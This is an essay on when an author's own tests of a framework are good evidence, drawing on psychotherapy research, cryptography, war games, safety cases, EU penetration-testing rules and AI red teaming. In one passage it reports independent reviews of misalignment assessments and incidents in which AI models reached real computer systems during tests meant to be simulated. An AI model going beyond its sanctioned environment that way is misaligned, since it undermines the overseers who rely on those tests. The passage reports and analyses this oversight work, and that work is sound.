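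In 2013, Thomas Munder and colleagues combined 30 earlier reviews and found a much weaker link, with an average correlation of 0.26. They also found that the link tended to be stronger in reviews whose authors believed that allegiance biases results, so allegiance may also bias research on allegiance.

A correlation doesn't show that preferences distort results. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* points out that researchers may prefer a treatment because earlier trials found that it worked better. Preference may also go with skill. A team that developed a therapy has probably spent years learning to deliver it, and will train its therapists well. The therapy might then really help more patients when that team delivers it, and the trial would have measured that benefit accurately. Similarly, the consultant who has used the five signs for ten years may spot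 a sponsor losing interest long before a client with the same checklist would.

Skill can't be the whole explanation. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity* describes an earlier analysis by Munder and colleagues of 79 comparisons from 48 studies of depression and post-traumatic stress. The link between allegiance and better results was stronger in badly designed studies than in well-designed ones. If preferred therapies won only because the researchers were good at them, careful design should not weaken the link. More likely, researchers take less trouble over the rival therapy. Its therapists may be less committed to it, or deliver a version its supporters wouldn't recognise.

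Researchers can have this kind of bias without being dishonest. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* describes allegiance as a human tendency to believe in one's own ideas, and cites research suggesting that it does less damage when researchers acknowledge it. The paper also cites an analysis of depression treatments that included non-directive supportive therapy, in which the therapist mainly listens and doesn't steer the patient. Researchers often use this therapy as a comparison for the treatment they favor. Once the analysis accounted for allegiance, supportive therapy was as effective as the other therapies.

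Evidence from psychology is mildly against the idea that outsiders fail to reproduce results because they are less skilled. In the project that repeated 100 findings, the strength of the original evidence predicted success better than the replicating team's experience and expertise did.

### Flaws that outsiders miss

A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, so NIST, the US standards institute, held a public competition for replacements. One entry, SIKE, grew out of a design that David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011. Cryptographers studied the design for over a decade, and in early July 2022 NIST kept SIKE in the competition for further study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed how to recover the secret key of its smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor.

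Their attack used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before the design was published. Christophe Petit had given a warning in 2017 by breaking variants of the scheme with unusual settings, but for years no one managed to extend this work to SIKE itself. Schneier's law is about one designer's blind spot, but here the whole profession had missed the weakness. Jao said afterwards that the mathematical literature contains a great deal that cryptographers don't understand well.

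In 2023, Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who had entered designs of his own, found that attacks had brought 48% of the competition's 69 first-round entries below the required level of security. The designers, many of them experts, had presumably all tried to break their own entries first. Of the 48 entries still unbroken at the end of the first round, a quarter were broken later. Among the 28 that NIST selected for the second round, the figure was 36%. The higher rate is more likely because attackers concentrated on entries that could still win than because NIST's experts chose weaker designs. Some of the rejected designs are probably unbroken only because nobody has tried to break them.

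Outside tests can therefore be weak for the same reasons as an author's own tests. If two strangers looked at the five signs over lunch and found nothing wrong, their verdict might be weaker evidence than the consultant's 40 challenges.

### A right conclusion with a weak test behind it

Several AI companies publish assessments of how dangerous their own models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that its Claude models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. The report lists limitations, including that the models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, and has a section in which Claude reviews the assessment.

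METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of these reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

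In other words, they accepted the conclusion but thought the test had a low detection rate. These judgements are consistent, because a reader can have other reasons to think the risk is low. Similarly, a client who knows that a project's main supplier has just gone bankrupt could agree with the consultant that the project will fail and still be unimpressed by the five signs.

METR's earlier reviews had reached much the same position. In March, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 mainly over how sensitive Anthropic's tests for misalignment were. In May, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, which relied partly on a survey of the model's users. METR objected that the sample was small and the answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing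 answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

The newest review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is less favorable to Anthropic. METR, which had extensive access to private data, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Even when an author writes down a condition beforehand, outsiders can disagree with the author about whether it has been met.

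These reviews are only partly independent. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and outsiders who see only what an author supplies may share the author's blind spots. They also described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Sometimes an author finds a flaw while preparing material for someone else. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting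 material for METR and which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The mistake in the first search was apparently in the choice of transcripts, so searching the same 141,000 more carefully would not have revealed the fourth incident.

### From failure rates to likelihood ratios

All this work had passed some test by its authors before outsiders tested it, so the failure rates measure what share of the work that passed was flawed. The likelihood ratio depends instead on what share of the flawed work passed. To calculate that share, someone would also have to count the defences, ciphers and theories that their authors broke and quietly abandoned.

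At most two of the nine image defences were sound, so the odds that a defence was sound after passing its authors' tests were at most 2 to 7. If one in ten such ideas is sound before testing, the prior odds were 1 to 9, and passing the authors' tests improved them by a factor of at most about 2.6. If one in five is sound, the factor is at most 1.14. Nobody knows which starting figure is right, but with either one, passing the authors' tests is only weak evidence that a defence is sound.

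A reader often doesn't need the ratio. Someone who reads that a new image defence has survived its author's attacks can start from how often earlier defences that survived such attacks later failed. That failure rate already accounts for the author's testing, so the reader should raise the odds further only if this author's testing was better than usual. Psychologists seem able to think this way about their own field. When Clearer Thinking's *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* asked experts how many recent studies from leading journals would replicate, their average prediction was 55%, close to what the large projects have found for older work.

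These failure rates vary too much between fields for any one of them to apply everywhere. They also leave out flawed work that nobody has broken yet, which in June 2022 would have included SIKE. The difficulty for the consultant's client is that nobody seems to have recorded failure rates for frameworks that predict which projects will fail. Using psychology's figure of about one half would probably be generous to such a framework, since the psychology findings had also passed peer review at a journal.

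## How do red teams tell a real test from a ceremonial one?

Since nobody seems to know how often frameworks like the five signs fail, the client has to judge how the consultant tested this one. Professional red teams know this problem well, because some organisations pay for tests they don't intend to fail. A test is ceremonial if someone runs and reports it even though it was very unlikely to produce an unwelcome result, so surviving it has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

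*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces red teaming back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion. The Catholic Church, for example, used to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against making someone a saint. By the 1960s, the US military had a "red team" play the Soviet Union against a "blue team" playing the United States. The term later spread to computer security and then to AI companies.

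Under the UK Ministry of Defence's red teaming handbook, a red team serves an "end user", the person who has to make the decision, and should work independently. In *Red Team* (2015), the security analyst Micah Zenko adds that the boss must want the criticism and be willing to act on it. The team should be far enough outside the organisation to be objective, but know it well enough to find what matters. It should also keep changing its methods so that nobody can prepare for them. A red team therefore needs independence, access, freedom to choose its line of attack, and a sponsor who has to respond to what it finds.

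### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the US military held a war game that cost about $250 million and involved 13,500 people. Joint Forces Command, which ran it, wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", the idea that better information and technology would let US forces win wars quickly. The game combined computer simulations with real troops in a fictional conflict set in 2007.

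A blue team of 350 people played the United States, and a red team of 90 played a rogue commander in a Persian Gulf country. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the red team. In an earlier game, the controllers had announced that the United States had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the blue commander had never known where they were. Joint Forces Command then told Congress that the earlier game had supported its ideas. For the new game, the command's head, General Buck Kernan, promised "free play" and said the red team could win.

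In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) reports that Blue sent an ultimatum ending with a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack and struck first, firing missiles from land, aircraft and commercial ships and sending in speedboats full of explosives. In five or ten minutes his forces sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier. Kernan told the controllers to refloat them, because real troops were waiting to practise a landing.

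In his own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper writes that a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience assessed the damage from the attack, and later took one cruiser off the list of losses after learning of a fault in the simulation. The controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship. According to Van Riper, they worked backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue.

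The controllers also restricted what the red team could do:

- Red could not start a fight at night. By 29 July, the rules for land forces said that Blue could.
- Red had to switch on its air defences so that Blue could find and destroy them. The controllers planned to switch off any that survived.
- Red could not shoot at Blue's troop transports or use its chemical weapons.
- When Blue couldn't gather enough force to capture four islands, the controllers had Red surrender two of them.
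- When Blue couldn't find the red commander, the controllers scripted his movements each day until Blue killed him, as planned, on 9 August.

From 29 July the exercise director sent orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Van Riper stepped down as commander six days into the game and stayed on as an adviser.

Van Riper's report rates how much each restriction limited what the military could learn. It rates the effect of the repeated changes to the night rules as minimal, but the effect of losing an enemy who could think and adapt as very significant. Van Riper concluded that the controllers had settled the result by 31 July, and that Joint Forces Command could present the game only as training.

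### The organisers' defence

Kernan answered these criticisms at a press briefing that September, recorded in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. The military had certain transport aircraft for only 36 hours and had to test many other things in that time. In a real war, commanders could have waited for chemical weapons to disperse or landed somewhere else.

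Kernan also thought the sinking of the fleet was partly an accident of the simulation. The real ships had to stay in training lanes near the American coast, so the software placed their simulated versions close to the enemy's shore, where the navy would not normally have put them. The controllers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because these kept attacking civilian traffic.

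These are good reasons to doubt that a real fleet would have sunk so easily. But the simulation also had faults that helped Blue. Blue's ships fired interceptor missiles that the navy didn't expect to have until 2008, a year after the imagined war. The controllers corrected for faults that hurt Blue much more readily than for faults that helped it, like the consultant who double-checks only the projects that count against the five signs.

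Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiments, made a different defence. Cash distinguished an opposing force, which fights the blue team, from a red team, which attacks the idea behind the plan. Cash claimed to work hard to make new concepts fail, and said the surprise attack had exposed a real weakness because Blue's new intelligence system hadn't warned the staff. Kernan's remarks at this briefing partly support Cash. Zenko writes that officials told the press every major concept had passed, but Kernan said only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and the new intelligence system was not one of them.

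However, the plan for analysing the experiment defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept of rapid decisive operations, but not rejecting it. Joint Forces Command later admitted in its final report that the controllers had restricted the red team until "the end state was scripted".

Refloating the ships was reasonable, since ending the game would have wasted the chance to learn more. Recording the sinking as a defeat and treating the rest as a separate trial would have been enough. The opening attack was a real test of Blue's plans, despite its faults. The later days may have been a good test of whether a general could plan a landing from an aircraft, and Kernan said that this had worked well. But they could hardly show that Blue would beat an enemy free to fight back.

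Ignoring an unwelcome result can lead to heavy losses. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) describes a Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway in which several Japanese carriers sank. The umpires cancelled the sinkings because they didn't want to offend their superiors. Japan lost four carriers in the real battle.

### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

A test can become ceremonial even if nobody scripts it. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when leaking fuel touched a very hot pipe. This danger had existed for decades. The aircraft had a recent safety case, a document that uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

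The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the British government. His *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. But the people who worked on it assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. When the manufacturer, BAE Systems, presented its part as finished, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, supported the safety case without properly checking it.

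Thirty years of flying was some evidence that the Nimrod was safe, but the safety case was supposed to find dangers that those flights had not yet revealed. Its authors should not have used the flights as a reason to look less hard.

Nancy Leveson argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage engineers to look for evidence that a system is safe, because that is what they have to show. She would rather have them look for ways it could be unsafe.

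Defenders of safety cases reply that the format can require this search. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and call them "risk cases", to draw attention to what could go wrong. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask authors to look for "defeaters", reasons their argument might be wrong, and to record how they dealt with each one. This should help, and a written argument at least gives a critic something to attack. But the list will leave out anything in the author's blind spot, so someone else should look for defeaters too.

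### When a bank may attack itself

The European Union has had to decide when to trust a financial company to test itself. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), passed in 2022, requires selected banks, insurers and other financial companies to run a "threat-led penetration test" at least every three years, unless a regulator changes the interval. A red team attacks the company's live systems using real attackers' methods, and the staff who defend those systems don't know about the test.

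A company may use its own employees as the red team if it meets three conditions in Article 27:

- The regulator has approved the use of internal testers.
- The regulator has checked that the company has enough resources and has avoided conflicts of interest in designing and running the test.
- An outside firm supplies the threat intelligence, which is research into who might attack the company and how.

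Under Article 26, a company that uses internal testers must hire external ones for every third test. With one test every three years, up to nine years could pass between external tests. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank classes as significant, must always use external testers.

According to its preamble, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, the law allows internal testers so that companies can use the resources they already have. The preamble doesn't claim that internal testers are as good as external ones.

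*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the technical standards, classifies a team that mixes insiders and outsiders as internal, so a bank can't avoid hiring an external team by adding one outsider to its own. An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the company or its group's technology provider for the past year. The company must state in its reports that it used an internal team.

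The standards also divide up the five decisions in any test:

| Decision | Who makes it under the EU standards |
|---|---|
| Choosing the challenges | The outside intelligence firm proposes attacks, a small team in the company selects at least three, and the regulator approves the plan |
| Carrying them out | The testers, for at least 12 weeks |
| Judging success | The plan names "flags" in advance, which are the main targets that the testers try to reach |
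| Stopping | The company, the testers, the intelligence firm and the regulator's test managers have to agree |
| Reporting | The testers and the defenders each write a report, and the company sends the regulator a summary |

If the testers get stuck, the company can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. This keeps one strong defence from hiding the weaknesses behind it. In Millennium Challenge, by contrast, the controllers helped the side that was supposed to be tested.

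After the test, the company has to give the regulator a plan for repairing each weakness, including its cause and who is responsible for the repair. The regulator then certifies that the company followed the rules for the test, not that its systems are secure.

### What AI companies called red teaming

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises on AI models. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it, or what should happen afterwards. Some exercises tested for particular dangers, such as risks to national security, and others for "harmful" behaviour in general.

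The testers' resources also varied. In two exercises, experts worked for six or seven months before the model's release, while members of the public typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some testers with little time kept trying the kind of attack that worked most easily, which left harder kinds untested.

Every exercise found problems, including some that other methods seemed to have missed, but none led a company to withhold its model. A company can fix a problem and then release the model, so a release doesn't show that the exercise was ceremonial. But the companies often published too little for outsiders to tell whether they had fixed the problems, and gave examples of harmful behaviour in only half the cases. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a conflict of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team may recommend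 it but have no power to enforce it. They conclude that offering red teaming as the answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater".

Feffer and colleagues relied on what companies had made public by early 2024, and some practices have improved since then. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) recommends imitating real attacks on complete products, not just testing the model, though it acknowledges that many questions about method remain open. Outside organisations such as METR now publish reviews of some companies' risk assessments. But *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that most red teaming focused too narrowly on technical flaws in models.

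Formal standards have developed slowly. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) gives general guidance on testing AI systems. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, work on a separate part about red teaming began in April 2025. The page still listed it as a project in May 2026. InDiplomacy (2026) reported that Singapore has proposed a further standard covering both red teaming and benchmarks.

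### Eight marks of a real test

The cases suggest eight things that a client could check about the consultant's 40 challenges.

| Mark of a real test | Case that shows why it matters | The consultant's test |
|---|---|---|
| The tester is free to choose the attack | Van Riper's surprise attack exposed a weakness, and the later scripted fights could not | The consultant chose every challenge |
| The tester has enough time and access | People with under an hour kept to the easiest attacks on AI models | The consultant had years, but only ever saw software projects |
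| The tester doesn't assume the framework is sound | The Nimrod's engineers thought it was "safe anyway" | The consultant has sold the five signs for ten years |
| Somebody defines success in advance | EU testers have to reach flags named in the plan | The consultant decided what "failed" meant case by case |
| Bad results stay in the record | The controllers recorded four lost ships instead of 19 | The hospital counts as a survival because of its car park |
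| Rejection is a possible outcome | The plan for Millennium Challenge allowed only for validating or improving the concept | The consultant never said what would make them give up the five signs |
| Somebody has to respond to the findings | EU companies must plan a repair for each weakness, but Van Riper's report got no reply | Only the consultant saw the results |
| Readers can find out what the test left out | AI companies often didn't name the risks they hadn't tested | The write-up doesn't mention railways |

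A test can have the marks of a real one on paper only, so a client shouldn't just count them. For example, the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, and Millennium Challenge had a determined opponent whom Kernan had picked for being devious. The client will learn more by asking the consultant which challenge came closest to breaking the framework, and what they did about it. If the answer is the hospital and its car park, the client has learned more from it than they could from the score of 40 out of 40.

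Of the 40 challenges, the 30 famous failures were close to ceremonial, but the other ten may have been real tests. If each of those ten had a 10% chance of exposing a flaw, the likelihood ratio for surviving them is about 2.9 rather than 68, even with no blind spot. A client who started at 10% confidence should then end at about 24%, not 88%.

The client could also commission a real test, perhaps by paying a retired railway manager to attack the five signs for a month, with access to the client's project records and a written definition of failure. If the manager finds a tunnel that showed all five signs and opened on time, the consultant may reasonably ask to set it aside and carry on, as Kernan did with the fleet. The client should agree only if the report still counts the tunnel as a failure of the five signs and the manager, not the consultant, chooses the next project.

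## When is failing to break one's own framework good evidence?

The client would be wrong to ignore the 40 challenges simply because the consultant ran them. If the retired railway manager had used the same projects and the same definition of failure, and got the same results, the challenges would have had the same chance of exposing a flaw, so surviving them should raise the client's confidence by the same amount. Rejecting a claim only because of its source is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

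The source does matter when the client can't inspect the test. If the client has only the claim "40 out of 40", who made it is one of the few clues to how the testing went. An author who profits when the framework survives is more likely than a disinterested one to make that claim about a flawed framework, so the likelihood ratio is lower. The consultant's interest in the result matters much less if the consultant shares the project records and the rule for deciding what failed, because the client can then repeat the judging. The client still has to trust that the consultant left no challenges off the list.

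People do consider the source in this situation. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, asked 73 people to read short dialogues and rate from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be. The average rating was 5.6 when the evidence came from a reliable source, such as a research body, and 3.2 when it came from an unreliable one, such as interviews with passers-by. Relying on the source was reasonable because readers had no way to check the evidence.

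### Arguments from ignorance

An argument from ignorance infers that a claim is true because nobody has shown it false, as in "The five signs are sound, because nobody has found a flaw in them". Textbooks usually call this a fallacy and give examples like "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". But doctors reason similarly when they call a drug safe because large trials found no side effects. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) concluded in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that the textbook examples are weak arguments, not unsound ones.

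Hahn and colleagues show what makes such an argument strong. Let t be the probability, before testing, that a drug is toxic. Let d be the test's detection rate, and c the probability that a safe drug gets a clean result. Then

P(safe if the result is clean) = c(1 − t) / [c(1 − t) + d′t],

where d′ = 1 − d is the probability that the test misses a toxic drug. Suppose t is 50%, d is 70% and c is 95%. A clean result then makes it 76% likely that the drug is safe, while a bad result makes it 93% likely that the drug is toxic. If d is 95% and c is 70%, the two figures change places, and finding nothing is the stronger evidence. Hahn and colleagues think that real tests are more often like the first one.

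They also give an example about a staff picnic. You ask whether Smith is coming, and the organiser says he hasn't declined. This tells you almost nothing if nobody has answered the invitation yet, but if everybody has, Smith is coming. A source is "epistemically closed" if it would contain the information you are looking for whenever it exists. A train timetable is nearly closed, so if it doesn't list a stop at Hatfield, the train doesn't stop there. The consultant's 40 challenges are further from closed because they cover only software projects, so they could miss failures in other kinds of project.

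### Complete checks, proofs and track records

An author can sometimes check every case a claim covers. The 40 successful tests of n² + n + 41 were misleading evidence that the formula always gives a prime, but they prove that it does for every whole number n from 0 to 39, whoever did the arithmetic, as long as it is correct.

The consultant could do something similar with part of the framework. Each of the five signs is either present or absent, so there are only 32 combinations. The consultant could check in an afternoon that the framework gives exactly one verdict for each. This would rule out gaps and contradictions, although the verdicts could still be wrong.

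A proof can cover infinitely many cases, and readers can check it line by line, so they can rely on the proof itself rather than on the author's failure to find a mistake in it. But someone has to check it properly. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians generally accepted it until Percy Heawood found a mistake 11 years later. Kempe's conclusion was true, but nobody proved it until 1976.

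When neither a complete check nor a proof is possible, the author's record of giving up their own ideas can help in judging their failure to find a flaw. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, much like the states of a computer program. By the late 1980s he was one of its best-known critics. If someone like Putnam can't find a flaw in their own new theory, that is stronger evidence than the same report from an author who has never given up an idea. But Putnam took about two decades to turn against functionalism, so even he might not have found much in a month of self-criticism.

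Suppose ten of the consultant's earlier frameworks turned out to be flawed, and the consultant was the first to find the flaw in eight of them. If that record is a fair guide, the detection rate is 80% and the likelihood ratio is 5, which would raise a client's confidence in the framework from 10% to 36%. The true rate is probably lower, because the ten don't include frameworks whose flaws nobody has found yet.

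### Darwin's chapter on difficulties

Darwin gave a chapter of *On the Origin of Species* (1859) to difficulties with his own theory. He asked why we don't see countless intermediate forms between species, and how natural selection could have produced something as intricate as the eye. He wrote that if anyone could show that a complex organ could not possibly have formed through many slight changes, "my theory would absolutely break down", but added that he could find no such case.

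This author also reported that his framework had survived his own challenges, but readers could inspect the challenges and his answers. For example, he pointed to living animals with much simpler eyes, which showed that intermediate stages of the eye could be useful. He also admitted that some of the difficulties still staggered him. A reader who rejected his answer to one difficulty could still learn from the chapter where to attack the framework.

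The chapter was a weaker test in other ways. Darwin chose the difficulties and judged his own answers, and it is very hard to show that an organ could not possibly have formed gradually. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised a serious objection that the chapter had not dealt with. If offspring are a blend of their parents, a rare useful trait will be diluted away within a few generations as its owners breed with ordinary individuals. Darwin revised his book in response. The eventual answer, that inherited factors don't blend, came from a theory of heredity he had never conceived.

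### The No Alternatives Argument

Physicists sometimes trust a theory that nobody can test yet. String theory describes the basic constituents of matter as tiny vibrating strings, and testing it directly would take far more energy than any existing particle accelerator can produce. Some physicists have trusted it partly because they know of no other theory that does the same job. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, examine whether this is a good reason. The argument has two premises:

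1. A theory, H, meets certain requirements, such as fitting the existing data.
2. Despite a long and serious search, scientists have not found another theory that meets them.

Dawid and colleagues conclude that the failed search for alternatives is a reason to believe H. This is puzzling, because string theory doesn't predict what physicists will fail to think of. They link the two through the number of alternatives that exist, including those nobody has found. If there are few, the search is more likely to fail, and H is more likely to be right.

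*When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) restates the argument with four conditions. Let F be the failure to find an alternative, and let Yᵢ mean that exactly i alternatives exist.

1. Nobody is certain how many alternatives exist, so P(Yᵢ) is below 1 for every i.
2. H is less likely to be true if there are more alternatives, so hᵢ = P(H if Yᵢ) falls as i rises.
3. Scientists are less likely to find nothing if there are more alternatives, so fᵢ = P(F if Yᵢ) also falls as i rises.
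4. For someone who already knew the number of alternatives, the failed search would have no further bearing on H.

In conditions 2 and 3, it is enough that the probabilities never rise, as long as both really fall between at least two numbers of alternatives that might be the true one. The theorem then states that

P(H if F) > P(H).

The proof compares every pair of possible numbers, i and j. Each pair contributes an amount proportional to (hᵢ − hⱼ)(fᵢ − fⱼ). Because h and f fall together, both brackets have the same sign, so no pair counts against H and at least one counts in its favour.

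The support can still be tiny. Suppose H has either no alternatives or five, with equal probability, and is 90% likely to be true in the first case and 30% in the second. The initial probability of H is then 60%. If scientists would overlook all five alternatives 40% of the time, their failure to find any raises it to 73%. If they would overlook all five 95% of the time, it rises only to 61%.

Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the theorem therefore can't guarantee more than negligible support, and that the support would be significant only if the starting probabilities were implausible. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the probabilities it needs are plausible in a successful research field. The 2014 paper had suggested how to estimate them. If similar theories in the same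 field have repeatedly made successful predictions, there are probably few alternatives to find. Particle physicists, for instance, had argued since the 1980s that the Higgs mechanism had no alternative, and they found the Higgs boson in 2012.

Dawid's reply works best for a field like particle physics. Dawid and colleagues accept that they can't measure the argument's strength in philosophy, because philosophical theories have no record of empirical testing. The consultant's field has no such record either.

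Another critic, van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, thinks that condition 2 assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. Dawid and colleagues defend the condition by saying that scientists can't reliably pick out the true theory when false ones also fit the data. Van Basshuysen answers that scientists don't choose theories at random. Someone who thinks that only observations can support a theory has no reason to be less confident in H because there are unknown rivals.

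He also offers a counterexample with ten equally likely hypotheses, five of which imply some background assumption. When scientists rule out one of those five, the background assumption becomes less likely. He argues that this should lower each of the other four from 10% to 9.9%, although each now has one fewer rival. But ruling out the hypothesis was the only reason to doubt the background assumption, so he counts the same evidence twice, and his final probabilities add up to slightly more than 100%. His main objection doesn't depend on this example.

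### From missing rivals to missing flaws

Dawid and colleagues wrote about rival theories, but we can adapt their argument to an author's own tests by counting flaws instead. Let Yᵢ mean that the framework has exactly i flaws, H that it is sound, and F that its author has found no flaw. A framework is sound if and only if it has no flaws, so h₀ is 1 and every other h is 0. Conditions 2 and 4 are then true by definition, and van Basshuysen's objection no longer applies. Condition 3 requires only that extra flaws never make the author more likely to miss them all.

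The adapted theorem also implies that survival is some evidence if the author had any chance of finding a flaw, but it doesn't determine how much either. The client who went from 10% to 12% because of the consultant's blind spot meets all four conditions.

Dawid and colleagues also note that a failed search may only show that the problem is too hard for the people working on it. Similarly, an author's failure to find a flaw may show that the author is a poor critic. Suppose the client thinks the consultant is equally likely to be a good critic, who would find an existing flaw 90% of the time, or a poor one, who would find it 10% of the time. After the framework survives, the chance that it is sound rises only from 10% to 18%, while the chance that the consultant is a poor critic rises from 50% to 83%.

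Eva and Hartmann apply the same mathematics to missing arguments in favour of a claim. Under similar conditions, failing to find a good reason to believe something is evidence against it. They warn against "selective epistemic vision", which means counting the missing arguments on one side and ignoring those on the other. (Menon rejects their comparison with the No Alternatives Argument, but the warning doesn't depend on it.) The consultant has found no good argument against the five signs, but may not have found a good one for them either, such as a forecast that came true. If so, a client needs to know both facts to weigh the evidence.

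### Working on a framework without accepting it

Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it "as if it were true", from pursuing it, which means working on it. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026) explains that this distinction was meant to solve a puzzle about new theories. New theories have usually passed fewer tests than their established rivals, so if scientists worked only on the best-supported theories, a new one could never catch up. For example, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's early theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers was worth pursuing, although most research at the time favoured the view that acid causes them.

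When scientists decide which theory to pursue, they have to consider what it might achieve with more work, as well as how well established it is. If they only applied a lower standard of acceptance, *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) points out, they would always choose to work on the best-established theory. Laudan judged whether a theory was worth pursuing by how quickly it had been solving new problems, but Fischer objects that a brand-new theory has no past rate to measure. Its author's own tests may be the only record it has.

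In *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, Cabrera argues that the No Alternatives Argument is a better reason to pursue a theory than to believe it. If string theory is the only serious option, physicists can sensibly keep working on it even if they doubt that it is true. They can also pursue two theories that contradict each other, though they couldn't rationally believe both. According to IAI's *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, string theorists now often defend their work as worth pursuing and put less emphasis on how likely the theory is to be correct.

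The five signs may be worth more work after surviving the 40 challenges. Suppose they would save the client $1 million if they were sound, and the railway manager could settle the question for $50,000. At 12% confidence, the expected saving is $120,000, so the test is worth paying for. It would also have been worth paying for at the original 10%, so the small rise in confidence isn't what justifies it. The consultant's challenges were useful mainly because breaking the framework would have saved the client the $50,000. Cancelling a promising project because of the framework would require much more than 12% confidence.

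Survival alone isn't a reason to pursue a framework, because a framework with almost no content will survive any test. Cabrera mentions the old explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep. That explanation is almost certainly true, but it isn't worth researching.

Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, argues that taking this indirect kind of support seriously is a reason to work on alternatives rather than suppress them. Failing to find a rival is stronger evidence if people have really looked for one, so the client could also pay somebody to try to design a better framework than the five signs.

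## How can an author's own tests be made to count for more?

An author who can't find someone else to test a framework can still get more out of their own tests. Most of the measures take little effort, but several are useless once the author knows how the cases turned out.

The consultant should begin by preregistering the test, which means writing down beforehand what would count as breaking the framework and giving the dated note to somebody else. The consultant then can't change that standard to suit the result.

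The consultant should then decide in advance how many challenges to run, to avoid stopping after a lucky streak. The number can be based on the highest failure rate a client would accept. If the signs mislead in one project in ten, 29 randomly chosen projects have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If they mislead in one project in 20, the same chance requires 59 projects.

Before doing any more work on the framework, the consultant should have a colleague withhold some cases. With 60 project files, the colleague could pick 20 at random and leave the other 40 for developing and repairing the five signs. The consultant then tests the final version once on the 20 withheld files. The consultant can't have made any repairs in response to those projects, so the results are new evidence. But if the framework fails and the consultant repairs it again, the next version must be tested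 on fresh cases.

The consultant should log every challenge and repair in numbered entries, starting from the first challenge, so that a reader would notice if a failure were missing.

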